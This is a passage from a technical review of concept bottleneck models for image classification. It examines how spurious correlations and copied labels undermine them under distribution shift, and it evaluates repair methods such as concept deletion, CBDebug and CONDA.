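*Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers one of the few tests of a medical CBM on a naturally occurring shift. It trained models on 361 ovarian ultrasound samples from the Mayo Clinic and tested them on a separate, harder set of 644 that differed from the training data. The CBM performed much like the models without a bottleneck, and its accuracy improved noticeably only after corrections to its concepts. The study is small and covers only one organ, but it found no benefit from the bottleneck itself. Even corrections may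 not be dependable, since *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) states that interventions on unfamiliar medical images don't consistently improve performance.

The x-ray study suggests why a bottleneck might not help. On images from other collections, the standard models usually still detected most of the disease but produced many more false positives, as if their thresholds no longer suited the images. A CBM also has thresholds, so it could fail in the same way. If a new scanner makes every lung look slightly cloudier, the score for "lung opacity" rises in healthy patients, and a label predictor tuned at the old hospital will diagnose too many of them with disease.

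## When do concept labels carry a spurious correlation into the model?

Most of the CBMs that withstood a planted cue had learned their concepts from data without that cue. If the concept predictor learns from the biased data, concept labels may not protect the model and can even pass the bias on. The correlation can enter through the way the network learns to recognise a concept, through the annotations, or through the choice of concepts. A CBM can also fail because a test image has a concept value absent from training.

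### Green digits

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The concepts were the digit's number and its colour. All the odd digits were green in the training set, while all the even digits were green in the test set.

Every model failed, including an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a network trained without concepts. The number labels didn't prevent this, because a network can use colour to fit them. Colour separates odd digits from even ones in the training set, so the network needs shape only to choose among the five digits that share a colour. It has to distinguish a 3 from a 5 by shape, since both are green, but not a 3 from an 8. A detector that works this way fits every number label in the training set, but in the test set it will mistake a 3 for an even digit.

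In an ordinary CBM, colour is one of the concepts, so it can also affect the answer directly. Colour predicts the answer perfectly in training, so the label predictor can fit the training data without using the number. De Felice and colleagues' model, C²BM, prevents this direct effect. It arranges the concepts in a graph and predicts each one only from its direct causes. An algorithm found a link between colour and parity (odd or even) in the training data, and a language model then removed the link because colour doesn't cause parity.

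To see which path mattered, De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting the colour had no effect on any model, as expected if the models already recognised colours correctly. Correcting the number raised C²BM's accuracy to about 90%, a larger gain than for any other model, so most of C²BM's errors came from predicting the number wrongly. Removing colour from the rule had not made the model robust, because its number prediction still depended on colour.

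### Two concepts, one detector

A model can also use one concept to predict another. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated pictures of two to four 3D shapes each. The concepts were six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets). They made two of the shapes tend to appear together in the training pictures, then tested the concept predictors on pictures without this correlation.

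When the pair was the torus and the icosphere, the torus score stayed accurate at every level of correlation. The icosphere score became less accurate once the correlation reached about 0.9, or sooner with less training data. With a correlation of 1, the results depended on the pair:

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
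| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cone and cylinder | 98.5% | 44.5% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

In all five rows, the network seems to have learned one detector for two labels, which would explain the figures near 44% and 72%. Suppose a test picture is equally likely to contain two, three or four different shapes, chosen at random. Any two given shapes are then both present or both absent in 44% of pictures, so a detector that responded only to the torus would be right about the icosphere 44% of the time. A detector that responded to either shape would be right about each of them 72% of the time. If one shape is much easier to recognise, as the torus seems to be, the detector responds to that shape alone.

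Accuracy also fell for other concepts. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. A network that detects tori instead of cubes may never learn how a cube differs from a cylinder.

The number of exceptions, images that contain exactly one of the two correlated concepts, could explain the effect of the amount of data. When each concept is present in half the images and their correlation is $r$, a fraction $(1-r)/2$ of the images are exceptions. At $r=0.9$ this is 5%, or 500 of Heidemann and colleagues' 10,000 images. A training set of 2,000 images would contain 500 exceptions only if the correlation were as low as 0.5.

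They also found examples in real photographs. After they removed a bird's bill from an image, a concept predictor trained on the bird dataset still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still made two of the three predictions when they removed the whole head. On a German traffic sign showing the numbers 1 and 2, removing the 1 hardly changed the score for either number, while removing the 2 changed both scores.

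### Blue jays with yellow crowns

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, turned such examples into a large test. They generated 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The image generator had a similar problem to the CBMs, and tended to produce an ordinary blue jay when given a prompt for a yellow-crowned one. To get around this, they generated a second image of a bird that fitted the new attribute more naturally, and partly averaged the two during the early steps of generation. They filtered the results with a vision-language model and had people check a sample.

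They tested CBMs trained on the ordinary bird photographs. The table covers the 17 changed attributes that were among these models' 112 concepts:

| Model | Concept labels used in training | Predicted the new attribute | Still predicted the old attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CEM | class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% |
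| Independent CBM | instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM | instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Human volunteers | none | 94.0% | 3.2% |

With class-level labels, the two CBMs predicted the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it. In the blue jay example, the CBM output exactly the usual concept list for a blue jay. The CEM responded more to the change but still missed more than half of the new attributes.

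Bader and colleagues contrast the independent CBM's 40.8% with its 95.9% accuracy for the same attributes on ordinary photographs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 95.9% also counts attributes that the model correctly called absent. Another of their models almost never predicted "present" on the altered birds (0.39% of the time for new attributes), yet was 78.3% accurate on ordinary photographs. If it almost never predicted "present" there either, roughly a fifth of the labels must be "present", and the independent CBM must have found at least 80% of them. The fall to 41% is still large, even if it starts from 80% rather than 96%.

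The use of generated images could explain part of the fall, but is unlikely to explain most of it, because Bader and colleagues chose 33 species that an ordinary bird classifier had identified correctly in every trial image.

Training on instance-level labels made the CBMs less likely to predict the old attribute, but also less likely to predict the new one. Copying one list of attributes to every photograph of a species therefore can't be the only cause of the problem. The instance-level labels contain many errors, and the training photographs still show only natural combinations of attributes, so none shows a blue jay with a yellow crown, for example. Bader and colleagues suggest that too few combinations in training may be part of the cause.

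CLIP and similar networks, which learn from far more varied images, had the same difficulty. When choosing among possible values of an attribute, such as a crown's colour, they picked the new value 39% to 47% of the time and the old one 18% to 27% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

### Labels copied from the species

As with TravelingBirds, class-level labels allow a model to predict every concept label perfectly from the species. Suppose all crows have the label "black wing", but the wing is visible in only 70% of their photographs. A detector that relies on seeing the wing will not match the label in the other 30%, while one that recognises crows will always match it. Training therefore favours the detector that recognises crows.

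Instance-level labels would change this. Knowing that the bird is a crow would then only reveal that the label is "present" 70% of the time. The best possible log loss for a detector that knows only the species is

$$-0.7\ln0.7-0.3\ln0.3\approx0.61,$$

while a detector that checks the wing can reduce the loss to zero. Copying the labels removes the variation that would have made checking worthwhile.

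Saralajew and colleagues found that the copied labels agree with the original annotations of each photograph on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that crowdworkers were sure of raised agreement to just 84%, so doubtful answers aren't the main cause of the disagreements. In about 65% of the remaining disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present but the species list marks it as absent. This can happen when only a minority of a species has the attribute, for example the females.

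A CBM trained on class-level labels agreed with those labels 95% of the time and with the instance-level labels 81% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that agreement far above 82% is possible only by using clues to the species. This is a little too strong, because some disagreements are a single crowdworker's mistakes that the majority vote corrected, so a careful detector could score above 82%. But it could describe a wing that is out of view only by recognising the species.

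They also tested how well the recorded attributes identify a bird. The best classifier given the instance-level attributes instead of the photograph named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. CBMs given the photographs reached 58.2% when trained on instance-level labels and 72.6% when trained on class-level labels. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because a photograph shows the exact shade of a wing while the label is just "brown". But the patch experiment showed that much of the extra accuracy depended on a wide view of the image.

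The problem got worse when Saralajew and colleagues trained the patch-limited model jointly on concept and species labels. The accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while the accuracy of the concepts themselves fell from 90% to 71%.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 can limit ordinary leakage, but it doesn't solve this problem. A linear classifier using the CBM's class-level concept scores identified the species correctly 69.0% of the time before rounding and 68.5% after. The rounded list can still identify the species because the model learned to produce a list that does.

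Switching to instance-level labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. A CBM trained on instance-level labels agreed with them 80% of the time, but with the class-level labels 84%. The model may have averaged out some of the workers' mistakes. It may also have predicted what is typical of a species instead of what was in the photograph, which would fit Bader and colleagues' results.

Automatic annotation can also add a correlation by attributing properties of the background to the object. Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA about the attributes of can openers and letter openers, and it often answered that an opener was wooden because the table under it was. When they cut out the backgrounds and asked again, the share marked as wooden fell from 21% to 3% for can openers and from 41% to 11% for letter openers. A concept predictor that fitted the original labels would have learned to use the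 table to decide whether an opener was wooden.

Kim and colleagues relabelled "wood material" and "knife-like shape" this way, then retrained their CBM. Its accuracy on can openers photographed without a can, the hard cases in this dataset, rose from 80% to 90%.

### Concepts that name the background

Kim and colleagues used the same dataset to test a model with the misleading cue on its concept list. Most of the can openers in the training photographs appear with a can. The model, a CLIP-based one called Label-free CBM, uses concepts obtained by asking GPT-3 for an object's important features and for the things most commonly seen around it. The second question invites spurious correlations, and the resulting list included "a can", "a mailbox" and "envelopes".

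The model's two largest weights for "can opener" were on "a small, handheld tool" and "a can", and its two largest for "letter opener" were on "a long, thin blade" and "a pen". Kim and colleagues found that it tended to misclassify can openers when no can was in the picture.

Yet the model correctly classified 82.5% of the can openers without cans, compared with 68.0% for a standard model. This result calls for caution because the researchers chose this group in advance as the "worst" one. The model's average accuracy was only 78.0%, so it must have done worse on some other group. It may just have tended to answer "can opener".

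A misleading concept also does less damage when the list contains enough good ones. Suppose one real feature of the tool agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the presence of a can agrees with it 95% of the time in training. If the two are independent given the label, a logistic regression weights them in proportion to

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx2.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx2.9.$$

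The can has a larger weight than the real feature, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. If cans later have nothing to do with the label, accuracy drops to 50%. If the model also has a second real feature, as reliable as the first and independent of it, the two real features have a combined weight of 4.4 and outweigh the can when they agree. The can then determines the prediction only in the 18% of cases in which they disagree, so accuracy without the correlation is $0.81+0.18\times0.5=90\%$.

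Kim and colleagues tested this more directly with the MetaShift cats and dogs. The training cats were again on sofas or beds and the dogs with benches or bikes, but this time the test photographs included both animals. To build a concept list, the researchers first find words that correlate with the label in LLaVA's descriptions of the training images, then drop any concept that resembles one of those words. This removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy" from a list of 27.

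With the shorter list, the CBM identified 78.0% of the dogs. With a looser threshold that kept all 27 concepts, it identified 75.2%, while its accuracy over both animals was almost unchanged (80.6%, compared with 80.0% for the shorter list). Including the three openly named cues therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on dogs by about 3 points, though a difference that small could be partly chance.

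The filter is imprecise. For the openers, it removed "a can" but kept "a mailbox", "a kitchen" and "a counter". For Waterbirds, it removed "a beach or ocean scene", but also "a perching posture" and "a green body color", which describe the birds. Correlation with the label alone can't show whether a concept is spurious, because useful concepts also correlate with the label.

Even a list that names only parts of the bird can let a spurious correlation into the model if the scores come from a biased network, as happened with the CLIP-based models on Waterbirds. A spurious cue is easier to find when it is a named concept, such as "a can", because anyone can read its weight. If the "webbed feet" score depends on water, a list of bird parts won't reveal it.

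### Feet that were not in the training set

A concept list can also fail because it describes the training data too literally. In the robot task from *Measuring What Matters*, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. One relevant concept is whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are five pointy and five flat foot designs, but the training set contains only six of the ten.

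An annotator who has seen only the training robots might list the six designs as separate concepts and never write down "pointy". In the test set, 40% of the robots have a design that isn't on this list, so all six foot concepts are false for them. After a simulated user corrected every concept, the CBM had these accuracies:

| Foot concepts | Robots with familiar feet | Robots with unfamiliar feet |
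|---|---|---|
| Pointy or flat | 93% | 91% |
| The six familiar designs | 92% | 77% |

The corrections can't fix the second model, because it has no concept for whether an unfamiliar foot is pointy. In training, a foot that matched none of the listed pointy designs was always flat, but only because the other pointy designs were missing from the training data.

For a linear label predictor, the training data don't even determine what happens to such a robot. Let $f_1,\dots,f_6$ be the six foot concepts, $w_1,\dots,w_6$ their weights, and $r$ the contribution of the other body parts. The score is

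$$s=b+r+\sum_{j=1}^{6}w_jf_j.$$

Every training robot has exactly one of the six designs, so the $f_j$ add up to 1. We can therefore add any number $a$ to all six weights and subtract $a$ from the constant $b$ without changing any training score. But a robot with unfamiliar feet has $f_j=0$ for all six designs, so this change lowers its score by $a$. This is another failure of identifiability, and training on more robots with the same six designs can't fix it.

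An ordinary network trained without concept labels was correct on 88% of all the test robots. With six foot designs as concepts, the CBM was correct on 78% before corrections and 86% after. With "pointy or flat" as a concept, it scored 84.5% before corrections and 92% after. So the CBM beat the ordinary network only after corrections, and only with a concept that applied to new feet.

*Measuring What Matters* also tested three models that let the label predictor use image information beyond the listed concepts. They could in principle have recovered the missing foot shape, but none beat the ordinary network, even after every concept had been corrected. The CEM did encode foot shape, but in a form that didn't transfer reliably from familiar feet to unfamiliar ones. A simple classifier trained on the CEM's internal vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat feet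 99% of the time. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the label predictor was trained only on familiar feet.

Removing the concept labels from ECBM's training raised its accuracy by 8 points. Learning to recognize six particular designs seems to have left its image features with less information about the robot's type.

### What separates these failures from the successes

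The cases differ most clearly in whether the concept predictor's training data separate the concept from the cue. KnoBo's concept predictors learned from x-rays without the planted pairing, and Waterbirds contains some birds on the wrong background. In the coloured digits, the colour cue had no exceptions, and a network can detect colour more easily than shape. TravelingBirds lies in between because its cue also has no exceptions but is harder to learn.

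*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that CBMs based their concept predictions on the right parts of the image when the annotations were accurate and the concepts appeared together in many different combinations. Whether the labels were class-level or instance-level did not determine this.

This is consistent with the audit of the bird labels, because a copied label is harmless if it is true of every image in the class. Copied labels cause trouble with birds because members of a species differ and parts of them are often hidden. The second condition may explain why instance-level labels did so little in Bader and colleagues' test, which changed the labels but not the combinations of attributes in the photographs. If the dataset had included blue jays of several crown colours, looking at the crown would have helped the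 network predict its colour.

These conditions concern the concept predictor. Even with accurate concepts, a label predictor can still rely on a spurious cue such as a can, or fail on an unfamiliar foot. To prevent this, the concept list must include enough real features to outweigh any spurious cue it contains, and its concepts must be general enough to describe cases missing from the training data.

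### How to detect each failure

Concept accuracy can be high on ordinary test data despite these failures, because such data usually contain the same correlations as the training data. For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues suggest splitting the test set into images where both concepts are present or both absent, and images where only one is present. If the network uses one concept as a stand-in for the other, its accuracy will be lower on the second group. They found this gap on the bird photographs, mostly for strongly correlated pairs. The method needs no new images, but the test set must already include enough images with only one of the two concepts. In their traffic-sign data, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images of each kind.

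Another approach is to hide part of the image. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, compare what happens when they mask the region that shows a concept with what happens when they mask the region of an unrelated one. Let $g_j(x)$ be the score for concept $j$ and $M(x,i)$ the image with the region for concept $i$ masked. For a sound detector,

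$$|g_j(M(x,j))-g_j(x)|$$

should be large for concepts that are present, while $|g_j(M(x,i))-g_j(x)|$ should be close to zero for an unrelated concept $i$. Raman and colleagues found that many concept models fail such tests, even when the data contain no shortcut. On the bird photographs, masking either kind of region changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and ProbCBM by at most 3.5 points.

Saralajew and colleagues' version of the test shows that a steady concept score can be misleading. Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the CEM's score for that concept by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random region lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring that body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and the concept scores would have given a reader almost no reason for the change.

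Masking also shows that the model uses species cues. In the patch-limited model trained on class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135, because the model often relied on the head for those too.

Replacing the predicted concepts with their true values helps to locate a fault. If the answer becomes correct, as it mostly did for C²BM's digits, the concept predictor got the concepts wrong. If the answer stays wrong, the fault is in the label predictor or the concept list.

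| Source of the problem | What can look normal | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept predictor uses a cue or another concept | concept accuracy on data with the same correlation | images that show the concept without the cue, or the cue without the concept |
| The annotations follow the species or the background | agreement with the training labels | new labels for individual images, and masking |
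| The concept list names the cue | the concept scores, which may all be correct | the label predictor's weights, and accuracy for every group |
| The list can't describe a new value | the concept scores, even after correction | values left out of training on purpose |

The last test is easy to run. Someone building the robot model could leave all the robots with one of the six known foot designs out of the training data, remove that design from the concept list, and then test the model on those robots. If accuracy dropped sharply even with every listed concept correct, that would show that the list needs a more general concept before the model is used on robots with new foot designs.

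## Can a concept bottleneck be corrected after the data have shifted?

People can fix some of a CBM's faults after a shift, but editing its concepts is often not enough. In principle, a CBM should be easier to repair than a standard model because its errors can be traced to named concepts. If a CBM mistakes a can opener for a letter opener, someone can see which concept score was wrong, or notice a large weight on "a can", and change that score or weight. In a standard network, the cause of the same mistake lies somewhere among thousands of unnamed numbers, and the usual remedy is to retrain the network on labelled images from the new setting.

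This works only if the fault lies in something with a name, and if the rest of the model still works after the change.

### Correcting concepts in noisy photographs

Once someone corrects every concept in a strict CBM, the label predictor receives the same inputs whether the photograph is clear or noisy, so the noise can no longer affect the predicted label.

A CEM works differently because it represents each concept by a vector. For an image $x$, it computes one vector for "present", $c_i^+(x)$, and another for "absent", $c_i^-(x)$, then mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

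$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^+(x)+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^-(x).$$

If an expert marks the concept as present, $\hat p_i$ becomes 1 and the label predictor receives $c_i^+(x)$. But the network computed that vector from the image, so it still contains other information from the image. On familiar images, this leakage helps compensate for missing concepts. On a noisy image, the vector can take values that the label predictor never received in training, and the correction does not change them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can also make predictions worse by removing useful leaked information, as in the cancer-treatment example.

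Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a minimum standard for interventions. A corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. Otherwise, the user would do better to ignore everything else the model took from the image. Among the models that use extra image information, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. Its vectors are

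$$c_i^{\pm}(x)=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x),$$

where $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ are fixed vectors, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ is an adjustment computed from the image, and $H$ is the entropy of the concept prediction, which runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (a 50% guess). At a predicted probability of 0.99, the adjustment keeps 92% of its size. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.7 only 12%. Noise tends to make the predictions less certain, which shrinks the adjustment. Training also drops adjustments at random, so the label predictor learns to manage without them.

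MixCEM gained most on animal photographs when the models had only a tenth of the 85 concepts. On noisy images with corrections, its accuracy was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's and 41% higher than IntCEM's, a CEM trained to be corrected. On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was slightly less accurate than the CEM, scoring 88.7% against 90.1%. A strict CBM scored 76.3% because so many concepts were missing.

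Without corrections, MixCEM gives little protection. On the bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, and the CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%. The entropy rule can't help when a shift leaves the model confidently wrong, as a misleading background might. Even so, on TravelingBirds with an incomplete concept set, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than 10 points once every concept was correct.

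Corrections from a real expert would probably help less than the experiments suggest, because an expert can correct only what is visible. The simulated corrections for birds and animals come from class-level attribute lists, so each one is also a clue to the species, even if noise hides the relevant part of the animal.

A person can intervene without knowing how the data have shifted, but must be able to identify the concepts in each new image. Each intervention corrects the model's prediction for only one image.

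### Corrections that spread to other concepts

With a causal graph, correcting one concept can also update others. In an ordinary CBM, correcting "smoker" changes only one input to the label predictor. De Felice and colleagues' C²BM predicts each concept from its direct causes, so if smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes breathlessness, correcting "smoker" updates the other two as well. In their tests, C²BM gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than models without a causal graph.

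A correction can also block an unwanted influence. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring task using photographs of faces. In this task, being "attractive" affects whether a person counts as "qualified", and being "qualified" and having a pointy nose determine whether the person should be hired. Fixing the value of "qualified" should stop attractiveness from affecting the decision, and in C²BM the effect fell to 0.0%. In a CBM with a linear label predictor, it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept feeds directly into the decision.

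The result is zero by design, because C²BM's graph has no other path from "attractive" to the decision. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the graph is. On one test network with 52 true links, the automatically built graph had 18 incorrect links.

A shifted image can also affect C²BM after a correction, because the model computes the weights between concepts from the image. This may explain why C²BM made some mistakes on the coloured digits even when given the correct number, which determines the answer.

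Using a causal graph requires knowing which concepts cause which, but not how the new data will differ.

### Deleting a concept

Deleting a spurious concept changes the model once, for all images. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports an early test of this on MetaShift. In a model trained on photographs of tables with dogs, for example, the researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table". Across ten shifts, simple edits like this gave almost half the improvement of retraining on the test setting. They helped less in a hybrid model, whose side channel could still contain information about the deleted concept.

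A 2026 version of the test had worse results. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* tests models with about ten concepts per class on six MetaShift shifts. In one shift, most training photographs of beds contained cats, while the test photographs contained dogs. Deleting "cat" from a linear CBM cut its accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on the other four classes (airplanes, cars, cows and keyboards) stayed the same or rose.

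The same paper introduces HCBM, whose label predictor fits a curve rather than a straight line to each concept's effect. HCBM's accuracy on beds fell only from 87% to 82%. Averaged over all six shifts and all classes, deletion lowered the linear model's accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% and HCBM's from 84.8% to 83.1%.

The paper concludes that the linear model had relied entirely on cats to recognise beds. But before the deletion, the model correctly identified 78% of the beds with dogs. Its "cat" score was probably fairly high for dogs too, and photographs of airplanes or keyboards are unlikely to contain either animal. If so, the "cat" concept was spurious but still useful on this test.

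Deletion can also fail when the remaining concepts are good enough. Suppose a model predicts "bed" when

$$-2+5\,(\text{cat})+1\,(\text{mattress})>0,$$

where each concept is 0 or 1. Without "cat", the highest possible score is $-1$, so the model never predicts "bed", even when there is a mattress. The mattress concept still separates beds from other objects, but the constant is now wrong. Changing it from $-2$ to $-0.5$ would fix the model.

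HCBM had a similar problem on a version of Waterbirds whose training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds. The researchers deleted background concepts such as "harbor" and "tree", first without retraining and then with it:

| Test group | Original HCBM | Background concepts deleted | Deleted, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% |
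| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |

Deletion alone made the model predict "landbird" much more often, which raised its accuracy on both groups of landbirds and lowered it on both groups of waterbirds. Retraining mostly removed this tendency and made the model more accurate than the original on both mismatched groups. But the retrained model still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

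The paper also reports that after deletion, a linear CBM had 0% accuracy on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones, and it attributes this to a loss of all useful signal. But a model with no signal would give every bird the same answer. A model would have to sort the birds perfectly by background to get these accuracies, so the figures may contain an error.

Someone editing the model can also strengthen concepts. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* describes medical CBMs that fail on images from a new source because some confusing concepts activate when they shouldn't and some useful ones activate too weakly. The proposed repair masks the confusing concepts and amplifies the weak ones.

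A spurious concept can be deleted only if someone knows which one it is and it is on the model's list of concepts. The deletion itself requires no images from the new setting.

### Deleting and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why deleting concepts may not be enough. The remaining concepts may contain some of the same information, and the model may have learned little besides the shortcut. Ordinary retraining doesn't reliably help, because the training data still contain the correlation. In one example, a retrained model used "bamboo" instead of "forest" and "tree" as evidence for a landbird.

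Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. A user looks through the model's concepts and marks the spurious ones for deletion.
2. CBDebug scores every training image for the deleted concepts. A high "lake" score then serves as an approximate label for a lake in the background.
3. It gives more weight to images that go against the correlation.
4. It alters some of the images that follow the correlation by mixing in a picture of a deleted concept. A waterbird on a lake might get a patch of bamboo but keep the label "waterbird".
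5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

For the third step, let $v$ be an image's scores for the deleted concepts and $y$ its label. CBDebug makes a copy of all the $(v,y)$ pairs and shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between $v$ and $y$. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, and gives each image the weight

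$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\approx\frac{p(v)\,p(y)}{p(v,y)}.$$

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and 95% of birds are on the matching background. Each matched image gets a weight of $0.25/0.475\approx0.53$ and each mismatched one gets $0.25/0.025=10$, so the four combinations of bird and background count equally. If the training set has no mismatched images, weighting can't add them, so the altered images may be needed.

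Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns its own concepts, in the form of image patches, while the post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score images for concepts written as text. Neither needs concept labels for its training images. Six people marked spurious concepts for both models, and a language model also did so for the post-hoc CBM. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

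| Model and data | Feedback from | Original | Deletion only | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | people | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | people | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | people | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | language model | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | people | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
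| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | language model | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM, faces | language model | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

The largest gain with human feedback was 26 points. The language model's feedback gave a gain of almost 43 points on the faces, which the human volunteers didn't work on, but average accuracy there fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Neither kind of feedback is clearly better where both are available. On Waterbirds, results with the language model's feedback were about 6 points higher, but results from the human sessions had a standard deviation of 16 points.

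Deletion alone hurt the post-hoc CBM and slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200. Reweighting without altering any images did slightly better than the full method for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds and the faces, but worse in the other tests.

Enouen and Galhotra also report that CBDebug can outperform JTT and LfF, two older methods for reducing shortcuts without human guidance. The repaired models are still not especially robust. The repaired PIP-Net, which is built on ConvNeXt-tiny, scores 79.4% on Waterbirds, slightly below the 81.6% that Alshami and colleagues reported for a standard ConvNeXt-tiny without repair.

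CBDebug needs the original training data and someone who knows which concepts shouldn't matter, but it doesn't need images from the new setting. When a user marks a concept as spurious, CBDebug treats it as spurious for every class. If a model had to recognise both cats and beds, a user couldn't remove "cat" as a clue to beds while keeping it as evidence of a cat.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

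A hospital that buys a new scanner may soon have thousands of new images but no labels for them. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, propose a method called CONDA for adapting CLIP-based CBMs in such cases. They distinguish low-level shifts, such as blur, which should leave the concepts unchanged, from concept-level shifts, such as a land background in place of water. CONDA has one step for each of three possible failures:

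| Failure | CONDA's step |
|---|---|
| A low-level shift changes the concept scores | Adjust the concept directions until each class's scores resemble those from training |
| A concept-level shift misleads the label predictor | Retrain the label predictor, keeping the concepts fixed |
| The concept list is missing something that the new data require | Add new concept directions and train weights for them |

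CONDA's first step needs the mean and covariance of each class's concept scores from training, but not the training images. All three steps also need labels for the new images, so CONDA makes its own. It uses either CLIP's prediction from the class names or a linear classifier's prediction from the image features, whichever is more confident.

CONDA's largest gain was about 28 points, for a post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. The table compares class-averaged accuracy with that of the two models that supplied the labels. The last two columns are for a CBM that learned its own concepts.

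| Shifted data | CLIP with class names | Linear classifier | Post-hoc CBM | With CONDA | Learned-concept CBM | With CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 60.7% | 45.0% | 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

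The adapted CBMs mostly ended up about as accurate as the better of the two models that labelled their data. On the corrupted images and tissue slides, the learned-concept CBM was already more accurate than both of those models, and CONDA lowered its accuracy. The 28-point gain on Waterbirds brought the post-hoc CBM to 60.7%. Guessing would give 50%, and CLIP alone scored 61.1%. CONDA can therefore make a concept-based model competitive again, but someone who only wanted accuracy could have used CLIP.

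Knowing the type of shift also helps users choose which steps to apply. For the corrupted images and tissue slides, adjusting the concept directions alone worked better than all three steps together. For Waterbirds and MetaShift, retraining the label predictor alone worked about as well as all three steps or better. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports that, for CLIP without a concept bottleneck, the best way to adapt also depends on the type of shift.

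In *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from CONDA on harder tasks. CONDA identified fewer than 1% of birds when there were 200 species to choose from, which isn't surprising because the CLIP predictor identified only 2%. But CONDA also scored about 14% on skin images, where the CLIP predictor scored about 70%, so poor labels can't be the only problem.

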